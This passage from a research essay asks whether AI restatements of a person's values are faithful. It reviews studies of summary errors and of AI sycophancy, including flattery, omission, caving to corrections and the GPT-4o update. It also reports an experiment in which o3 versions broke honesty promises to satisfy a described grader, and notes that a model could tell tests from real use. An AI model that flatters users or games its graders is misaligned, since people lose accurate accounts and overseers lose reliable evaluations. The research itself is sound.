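Unfaithful summaries usually add to the source and rarely contradict it. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested summaries of whole books and found that 95% of the faithfulness errors were additions with no basis in the book, while 5% misstated something in it. Ramprasad and colleagues studied unsupported inferences in dialogue summaries in 2024, and newer models still make them. An inference about Maria's guilt would add to what she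 said without contradicting it.

### Opinions and research findings

Summaries of public deliberation are closer to values, because they condense what people think about contested questions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, including on how well it represented them. General-purpose models used as judges agreed only weakly with these ratings (correlations never exceeded 0.4), so the researchers trained a small model on the ratings and used it to score 18 summarising models.

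To test how well summaries represented minority views, researchers asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Each person also said whether their opinion differed from most people's. The summaries were less representative of people who said it did, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. These gaps are small, and the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. But group size alone doesn't explain the gaps, because in a related check, randomly chosen groups of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

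The explanation for the gap may also apply to a restatement of one person's values, even though there is no minority to neglect. People who felt they were in the minority often hedged, with phrases like "I'm not sure", and the researchers think this made their opinions easier to overlook. Someone working out what they value will also hedge, and the remark they hedge may be the important one.

Research summaries provide the best evidence on overgeneralisation. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: turning a finding about particular patients into one about patients in general, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

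Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this sort, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That number rose to 80 when Peters and Chin-Yee explicitly asked for no inaccuracies in the prompt. The same prompt made broad conclusions more likely across the models they tested it on. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Claude's summaries stayed close to the originals, while LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in about 70% of cases. On full medical articles, the models' odds of producing a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of experts who had summarised the same articles for a medical journal's digest. That comparison did not include Claude.

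These percentages can't serve as error rates for restatements of values, because a restatement has to generalise from what Maria says about one decision to what she cares about. In a research summary, changing "patients improved" to "patients improve" counts as broadening the conclusion, but a restatement is supposed to use the present tense, as in "you value". Still, models seem likely to drop Maria's qualifiers as they drop a scientist's, and telling them to be accurate probably wouldn't reliably stop them.

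### Choosing a name for the value

Once a model has understood Maria's words, it still has to decide which value they express. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten basic values each text expressed most clearly. The models' first choice was right 68% of the time (86% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B), and the right value was among their top three 89% of the time. Two human annotators working independently chose the same value for only 62% of the texts, so some of the models' mistakes are matters of opinion. But on the 611 texts where both annotators agreed with the reference answer, the models were right only 71% of the time.

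Many of the mistakes were mostly in one direction. When a text expressed concern for everyone's welfare, models read it as care for people close to the speaker in about 30% of cases, but they made the opposite mistake in only 3%. They also mistook tradition for conformity much more often than the reverse. "Family looks after family" could express respect for how Maria's family has always lived, or worry about what her brothers would say. If a model labeled it conformity when Maria meant tradition, an adviser might try to free her from pressure she doesn't feel.

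Models can also find too many values in a text. In *Value Lens*, de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025) had the open model Llama 4 Scout label 7,600 short texts with the 19-value version of Schwartz's list. It found 48% of the values in the dataset's reference labels, but only a quarter of the labels it assigned were correct. A long restatement written this way would probably include something Maria recognised and a good deal she hadn't expressed.

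When models bring in values of their own, they rely mostly on a few. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Ten models judged each dilemma and gave reasons, as many times as human commenters had. The researchers then sorted the values in all these reasons into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People brought up some values relatively more often than the models did, including communication, inclusivity and child welfare.

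The comparison is a little unfair because it sets many commenters against one model answering repeatedly, and any single commenter would also look narrow next to a crowd. The models were also giving their own verdicts, not restating anyone's words. If a person explains their reasons clearly, a model can repeat them whatever its own habits are.

But people often don't explain their reasons. Maria never said why she can't give up her job. If a model supplies a reason, it will probably be autonomy, which could easily lead to a restatement like C. The same model may also write restatements for thousands of people, which would make the comparison with a crowd fair. If it fills in the same few values wherever people are vague, a developer who pools the restatements will conclude that people are more alike than they are.

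### What share of restatements might be unfaithful

These results allow a rough estimate of how often restatements would be unfaithful, though the experiments didn't count this directly. The source supported 96.4% of GPT-5's claims overall and 93.1% in everyday chats. If errors are independent, between 20% (1 − 0.964⁶) and 35% (1 − 0.931⁶) of restatements with six claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Omissions would be more common. GPT-5 kept about 82% of key facts, so if a person says five things that matter, about 63% of restatements (1 − 0.82⁵) would leave out at least one, again assuming independence.

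These figures are probably too high for a well-designed system. Errors tend to cluster in the same few summaries, so more of the others have none, and some apparent errors are the checker's own mistakes. A developer can also write a better prompt than "Summarize the above conversation" and use a newer model than GPT-5. But the calculation mostly ignores values stated too strongly or too weakly, smoothed-over conflicts, and badly chosen names for values. Even the clinical scribes, which are finished products, had a verified failure in a quarter to a third of their notes.

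A reasonable guess is that when a strong model restates a person's values from an ordinary conversation, between a quarter and a half of its first drafts are unfaithful to the person's words in some way that matters. The share is probably higher for a memory summary that covers months of chats. This range is partly judgement, and a study that checked restatements of values against transcripts could easily change it.

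The evidence on summaries applies to restatements of values more for some errors than for others. Models omit points and drop qualifiers when summarizing meetings, consultations and research, so they will probably do the same when restating values. Invented facts may be less of a problem, because a paragraph about what someone cares about contains few names, dates or figures to get wrong. Naming the value behind a person's words has no real counterpart in news or science summaries, and the studies using Schwartz's values suggest that models are noticeably worse at it than at repeating what someone said.

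All of these estimates measure accuracy against the source text or a reference label, so the share of restatements that misdescribe the person could be higher or lower. Either way, most sentences in a typical draft will be right, but enough drafts will contain an important error that Maria would need to read each one closely before approving it.

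## Sycophancy in restatements

If a model drops one fact in five at random, it will lose some facts Maria is proud of and some she would rather forget. The second premise fails when the errors lean towards what she would like to hear. Language models often make errors of this kind. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means saying what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy.

### How training on approval can produce it

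Developers start with a model that predicts text and train it on examples of good answers. Many then train it on human preferences. People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. The first model then writes many answers, and the developers adjust it so that answers the preference model scores highly become more likely. This can produce flattery even if nobody involved wants it. If people choose the more agreeable answer slightly too often, the preference model learns to score agreement a little higher, and the last step can amplify that small bias until the first model regularly agrees when it shouldn't.

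Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in Anthropic's published preference data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and used a regression to test which features predicted people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it wasn't fitted to, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. People were about 6% more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025).

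Recent work suggests that preferences are only part of the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a dataset with raters from five countries. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points.

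In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. After training on example answers alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. However, larger models that had been through preference training themselves wrote many of the example answers, so human preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly. Either way, even if a developer never rewards a model for restatements that people approve, the model is probably sycophantic from the start.

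### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

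OpenAI's checks before release are especially relevant to restatements. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day. The users had probably been honest about liking the model, but OpenAI had treated this as evidence that it behaved well.

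### Three ways it can spoil a restatement

The most obvious form of sycophancy is a flattering draft like restatement B ("You value compassion and balance"). *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models go to protect the user's self-image. Eight models were given 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people, and hedged in 87%, compared with 20%. The study also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from. The top comment on each post said the writer was at fault, but the models judged the writer not at fault 42% of the time on average.

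Not all of this would be a fault in a restatement. Cheng and colleagues count accepting the user's framing as a sign of sycophancy, but a restatement should accept that Maria believes family looks after family. *FIGS* (2026) objects that their scoring also penalises warmth. It tested replies written to be as cold as possible. These passed Cheng and colleagues' measures, but most failed *FIGS*'s own test of whether a reply gave the validation the situation called for. A warm restatement can still be accurate. The Reddit result is more worrying because the models judged people more kindly than other people did.

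Sycophancy can also work by omission. If Maria had added, "And honestly, I can't stand living with him," a model could leave this out and write a kinder restatement in which every sentence was true. It might also leave out the conflict between her father and her job, since pointing out that someone's commitments clash can sound like criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to ask the user to consider that person's point of view. In Maria's case, that person is her father, who may have views about where he lives.

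The third problem arises when the person corrects the draft. One common test, SycEval, has a model answer maths and medical questions, then challenges its correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Yang and colleagues ran it on the final versions of their three small models, which switched from a right answer to a wrong one at rates between 43% and 68%.

But *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's challenge may contain valid evidence, so it can be rational to change an answer in response. This applies even more to values, because Maria usually knows her own values better than the model does, so it would also be wrong to ignore her objections.

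The hard case is a correction that contradicts the transcript. Suppose Maria reads restatement A and replies, "I never said I wouldn't put him in a home. I'm open to it." A few minutes earlier, she had said she would never do it. She may have exaggerated the first time, changed her mind when she saw it written down, or decided that "never" makes her look unreasonable. A model that replaces the old sentence with the new one removes evidence that would help distinguish these explanations. It would do better to write, "You first said you'd never put your father in a home, and later said you were open to it," and ask her what had changed.

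A model that accepts every correction also makes the confirmation rate nearly useless as a measure of the model. If people can keep editing until they are satisfied, as in the interviews run by Klingefjord and colleagues, almost everyone who persists will eventually approve something, so a high rate mainly shows that the editing works.

### What a stored profile does

Chatbots increasingly use memory of past conversations to write restatements, and this can make them more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten situations from Reddit in which commenters had blamed the writer, with and without a student's chat history. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that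 the user had done something wrong.

Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Giving the first three models the full conversations instead raised their rates by only 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile contributed to the larger increases.

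Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with more models and invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't, and placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before each. The profiles raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. People who dislike being contradicted may therefore get the least reliable restatements.

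It is less clear whether a long conversation has this effect by itself. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated science and coding questions before the message, and agreement fell slightly. The two studies used different models and filler text, which may explain the different results.

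A confirmed restatement can become a profile of the person. If Maria approves restatement B and the chatbot stores it, its next conversation with her starts from a flattering paragraph about her, which may make its next restatement even more agreeable. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) suggests better memory design could prevent some of this. It found that existing memory systems increased sycophancy, while summaries that kept the assistant's side of the conversation produced less sycophancy than any off-the-shelf system tested and recalled facts just as well. If the chatbot had asked Maria what her father wanted and she had changed the subject, a record of only her statements would omit the question. However, the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as the history grew.

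### When a "yes" earns a reward

The sycophancy discussed so far comes from the model's earlier training. A developer could make it worse by rewarding the model whenever a person confirms its restatement, which is tempting because confirmations are easy to collect and seem to measure whether the restatement is faithful.

Three quantities determine what share of drafts people confirm: the share of drafts that are faithful (a), the share of faithful drafts that people confirm (h), and the share of unfaithful drafts that people confirm (f, the false acceptance rate).

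approval = a × h + (1 − a) × f

People approve more drafts when the drafts are more accurate, but also when the errors are harder to reject. If people confirm nearly everything, improving accuracy raises approval only slightly, and vagueness and praise are easier ways to get a "yes". For example, if people approve 95% of faithful drafts and 90% of unfaithful ones, making another 20% of all drafts faithful raises approval by just one percentage point (0.20 × 0.05).

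Suppose a model can write in two styles, with these invented figures:

| Style of draft | Faithful | Approved when faithful | Approved when unfaithful | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, like restatement A | 70% | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Vague and favourable, like B | 40% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At first the model uses the vague style for one person in five. People approve 84% of its drafts, and 64% of all drafts are faithful. Training on confirmations then leads the model to use the vague style for four people in five. Approval rises to 92%, while the share of faithful drafts falls to 46%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the product had improved.

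The exact figures don't matter much, as long as vague drafts are less faithful and easier to approve. If people rejected vague drafts as uninformative, the incentive would favor specific ones. This result doesn't require training, because a team that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most confirmations is also selecting for approval, much as OpenAI did when it relied on users' reactions to the GPT-4o update.

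Replacing the person with an automatic judge doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers, then had Claude Opus write scoring rules for each value, with instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rule for "user-centricity" rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which sounds like a sensible rule for restating values. They trained copies of a small Llama model with each rule and with its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules and 36.9% with their opposites, and it was higher with the rule for all 20 values. The effect was small, the values had been chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

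A more capable model might work out what earns the reward and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that left out safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish.

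The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, so the widening gap means the model became more responsive to the grader's preferences during training. It also followed the grader's preferences increasingly often across 14 coding tests about style.

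These were coding tasks, and released models do get safety training, so the percentages don't apply to a chatbot restating someone's values, but the reasoning behind the experiment does. A model that aims for the grader's approval behaves like one that does what the developer intended, as long as the grader rewards only the intended behaviour. If a "yes" is the reward, Maria is the grader. Both kinds of model would write restatement A if she rejected everything less accurate. They would differ only when she would also approve a less accurate draft, and then her "yes" can't show which kind of model wrote the draft she approved.

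### How well training against it works

Developers now measure sycophancy and train against it, with some success. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People are especially likely to talk about their values when discussing these two subjects.

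*Selling Sycophancy*, by Kerns, reports that Anthropic attributes the relationship figure partly to users pushing back more (in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% in general) and partly to Claude having only the user's side. An interview about someone's values is also one-sided, by design. Anthropic used its findings to train Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy fell in other subjects as well.

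In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy over Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use. This might make its test results look better than its everyday behaviour, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects.

Overcorrection was much worse when Cheng and colleagues simply asked models for direct advice, "even if critical". GPT-4o wrongly cleared 41% of the Reddit writers who were at fault, down from 52%, and wrongly blamed 10% of the others, up from 5%. One small Llama model wrongly blamed 61% of the others, up from 21%. A model restating Maria's values would make the same mistake if it told her that she puts her career ahead of her father, an unflattering claim that nothing she said supports.

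A good score on one kind of sycophancy doesn't guarantee a good score on another, either. Of the eight models Cheng and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash protected users' self-image the least, but in the original SycEval study it was the most likely to give way on questions of fact. Most of these tests measure whether a model disagrees with a user who is wrong. Maria has described herself, so the model has no mistake to point out, but it has to repeat the unflattering parts along with the rest. The second premise probably holds better for a recent model than it did for GPT-4o in April 2025, but a developer would have to test restatements directly to know.

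### Restating for somebody else

One way to test restatements for sycophancy is to change the intended reader. A researcher gives a model Maria's transcript and asks for two restatements of her values of the same length, one for her to read and one for a stranger. If the model isn't writing for approval, the two should differ only in their pronouns. If the version for Maria regularly leaves out that she can't stand living with her father and the stranger's version includes it, the choice of reader must be causing the omission.

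A model's drafts vary, so the researcher would need several for each reader. People would then compare each draft with the transcript, without knowing which reader the draft was for. The stranger's version could also be inaccurate, because a model might exaggerate someone's faults when they aren't there to object. Maria shouldn't be the only judge. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises the possibility that sycophancy is harder for people to see when it is directed at them, because agreement with what they already believe looks reasonable.

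Some published experiments test something similar. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang and colleagues kept an opinion the same but attributed it either to the user, speaking in the first person, or to a professor described as "they". According to Jain and colleagues' summary, models agreed more with the first-person opinions. Yang and colleagues describe a later version of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, which has 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts. One post in each pair is by someone the forum had cleared of wrongdoing, and the other tells the same story from the opposing side, so a model that clears both narrators is siding with whoever is speaking.

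Both experiments concern a model's own opinion or verdict, but a restatement reports what somebody else thinks, so changing the reader could have a larger or smaller effect on it. A developer could measure this effect before showing anyone a restatement, using only stored transcripts and a few people to read them.

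## Whether people notice a wrong restatement

Even a carefully tested model will show people some wrong restatements, which only the reader can then catch. To notice an error, Maria has to know what she values or remember what she said, and the restatement has to be definite enough to be wrong. To reject restatement C ("You care about your father, but your independence comes first"), she has to know how she ranks the two. To object when a model turns "I'd never put Dad in a home" into "You'd prefer not to", she has to remember how strongly she put it. Knowing her values or remembering her words wouldn't help her much with restatement B ("You value compassion and balance"), because it is so vague.

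Psychologists have tested these abilities for decades, mostly by showing people false accounts of themselves.

### Reversed answers

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. In the first experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other face, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some praised features that only the wrong face had.

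People may care more about their morals than about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried a similar trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

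The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements on the first page. When people turned that page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and after each one asked "so you do agree that...?", completing the question with the statement. A chatbot asks almost the same question when it shows someone a restatement to confirm.

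People noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, or just under half if we include people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their own opinion, according to all three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the participants' original answers.

People were more likely to catch a reversed rating the further their original rating was from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who said their moral opinions were strong in general did no better than anyone else. Politically active people caught more reversals on current issues than on general principles, which is a little discouraging because values are more like principles.

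### Elections, religion and AI answers

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. The researchers altered enough of people's answers on a policy survey to put them in the opposite political camp. When asked to explain altered answers, people corrected only 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant to show which coalition they favoured. The result was false for 92% of participants, and all of those participants endorsed it. They had little reason to object because they had just watched the experimenter add up the answers. Someone who approves each line of a long restatement may accept its conclusion for the same reason.

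*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) came closest to testing a screen where people can confirm or edit a restatement. Participants rated political statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The app had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale. Each answer had a "change" button beside it, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated.

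Participants who only had to read the statement aloud and say where they stood corrected 44% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 46% in the second. Those who also had to explain their answers corrected 53% and 56%. The effect of explaining was not statistically significant in either experiment once the researchers accounted for the strength of people's opinions and their confidence in them. Confidence made a clearer difference. In the second experiment, people's original confidence averaged 77 out of 100 for the altered answers they corrected and 58 for those they accepted. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more, but people who were more involved in politics didn't.

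People sometimes seem to miss wrong restatements of their religious convictions too. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. A substantial share endorsed and justified the reversed answers, and religious people detected the reversals about as often as atheists did.

Whether people notice a false answer may also depend on how flattering it is. *Depolarizing American voters* describes false feedback that made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates. The researchers suggest the results might have been different if the feedback had called people "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded. Noticing can also be partial. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident in reversed answers even when they didn't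 detect the reversal.

The highest failure rate comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a study of the work people do to train chatbots. It had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers in 20 comparisons. After four of these, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. But the texts were unfamiliar, on subjects such as why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participants probably had no stake in which was better. Some of their justifications fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so a person can apparently keep their own view in mind while approving a text that says something else.

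### How far this applies to restatements

Some of these people may have noticed the change and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) estimate that their participants noticed about two-thirds of the switches they didn't report. Noticing a change without reporting it would be a failure of the fourth premise, not the third. If the same were true of the moral survey, people would have missed about 18% of the reversals instead of 53%. But Grassi and colleagues used photographs, and when Hall and colleagues asked their participants several times afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, they got few extra reports. For moral opinions, the true figure is probably between 18% and 53%.

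Whether people notice a switch depends a lot on what they are judging. When asked afterwards which pictures Grassi and colleagues had switched, participants identified 84% of the switched colour photographs but only 43% of the switched faces. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misbehaviour, such as cheating in an exam. People seem good at rejecting false claims about particular things they have done, especially embarrassing ones.

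Forgetting doesn't fully explain the misses. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then later showed them their ratings with three of them changed by three points. People missed nearly 41% of the changes. When told that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials, and they remembered their original ratings no better when they had caught the change. Many could presumably have spotted the error by comparing the rating they were shown with the one they remembered. Maria may likewise remember saying "never" and still not compare it with the word on the screen.

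In some ways a restatement should be easier to reject than a reversed survey answer. The reversed answers appeared to be the participants' own, so those who noticed something wrong usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Maria knows that a model wrote the restatement and that models make mistakes. She has also talked about her father in her own words, which probably takes more thought than marking a scale. But answering quickly may not be the main reason people miss reversals, since people who spent longer on Hall and colleagues' moral survey were no better at catching them.

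In other ways, a model's errors should be harder to notice than the changes in these experiments. Most of the experiments reversed a whole opinion, while a model is more likely to drop a qualification or add a plausible motive. A restatement also mixes its errors with accurate statements.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People may also confirm a restatement because it is vague, a problem psychologists studied long before choice blindness. In the 1940s, a night-club graphologist offered to analyse the handwriting of the psychologist Bertram Forer, and cited clients' agreement with their readings as proof that the method worked. Treating a person's confirmation as proof that a restatement is accurate relies on the same reasoning. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded, then tried something similar on an introductory psychology class.

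Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on their results. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. The students rated the sketch's accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Forer published the result in 1949, and psychologists now use the term "Barnum effect" for people's tendency to accept general descriptions as accurate and specific to them.

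*The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a 1985 review, quotes examples of four kinds of statement from a 1955 paper by the psychologist Norman Sundberg. A model could easily write all four about Maria.

| Kind of statement | Sundberg's example | What a model might tell Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "you enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life" | "You want to do right by the people around you." |
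| Double-headed | "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times" | "You put family first, but you also need a life of your own." |
| Typical of the person's group | "you find that study is not always easy" | "You find it hard to see a parent grow old." |
| Favourable | "you are forceful and well-liked by others" | "You're loyal and responsible." |

The double-headed kind is especially awkward because people's values do conflict. Restatement A also has two sides: Maria won't put her father in a home, and she can't give up her job. But Restatement A would be false of most people, while the double-headed sentence in the table would be true of nearly everyone with a family.

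Recent work suggests that people judge AI predictions about themselves in much the same way. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then read made-up predictions about their future investing, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who received favourable predictions rated them more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than people who received unfavourable ones did. Those who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and a more reflective thinking style made no significant difference. However, the participants couldn't check the predictions on the spot, whereas Maria can compare a description with what she already knows about herself.

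Some people use chatbots as fortune tellers. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 23,000 posts and comments from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Users often called a reading accurate because it fitted their life or something that had already happened to them. Some were more careful and repeated the question or compared several models. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the users interviewed wanted emotional support more than accurate predictions, and that the readings rarely changed their decisions. People may agree that a reading fits them without relying on it much.

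### Telling a real profile from a false one

The Barnum effect would matter less if people rated accurate descriptions even higher than generic ones. In the same 1955 paper, Sundberg tested whether 44 students could tell the difference. They had taken the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that clinicians use. Each student saw a description that psychologists had written from the student's answers and a fake one made up of general statements, and picked which was theirs. Of the 44, 59% chose the fake. This suggests they couldn't reliably recognise the real description, but it doesn't show that people prefer fakes, because with so few students they could have been guessing.

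The physicist Shawn Carlson included a different version of this test in a 1985 study of astrology. Volunteers took another personality questionnaire and tried to pick out their own results from three profiles, two of which belonged to strangers. They did no better than chance. Vagueness explains this result less easily, because the wrong profiles were other people's real results.

Both tests probably underestimate how well Maria would do. Personality profiles use psychologists' terms, and the official profile may itself be wrong, so people may have good reason not to recognise it. Maria would be reading about her own father and job, so she would know immediately that a restatement about someone whose husband objected to her mother moving in wasn't hers. But familiar details could also make an error more convincing. Restatement C begins with her father, whom she does care about, so she may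 read the ranking that follows less critically.

### Whether people know their own values

Maria can check a restatement against her values only if she knows what they are. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, as Wu describes it, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and people explained their choice by differences they thought they had seen.

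*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) similarly found that people often mentioned quality and personalisation when explaining their preferences, but neither predicted which emails they wanted help with. The researchers suggest that people gave reasons that sounded professionally acceptable. Someone explaining their values to a chatbot could do the same.

Many philosophers, on the other hand, think people have a special authority about their own minds. One argument, from Gareth Evans and later Richard Moran, starts with how people answer questions about themselves. If someone asks Maria whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky and doesn't examine her own mind. If someone asks whether her father's care matters more to her than her independence, she thinks about her father and what she owes him. Her answer is more than a report, because in giving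 it she makes up her mind and commits herself to a view, which nobody else can do for her.

People in the stockings experiment knew which pair they had chosen and were wrong only about why, so the experiment doesn't refute this. Choice blindness seems to be a stronger objection, because people were apparently wrong about the choice itself. But some of them may have changed their minds when they saw the false answer. If so, they told the truth about their current opinion without noticing that it was new, and their "yes" was still no evidence of what they had thought a few minutes earlier.

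Maria has the best claim to say what she values for its own sake. But her account of what guides her choices is a claim about causes, and Nisbett and Wilson give good reason to doubt it. She might sincerely say that she keeps her job because the work matters to her, when she keeps it mostly because she is afraid of debt.

Maria's "yes" should therefore count for more when she is confirming that something matters to her than when she is confirming how she decides. Rankings of her values are often about how she decides. She may not know whether her father or her independence comes first until she has to choose between them.

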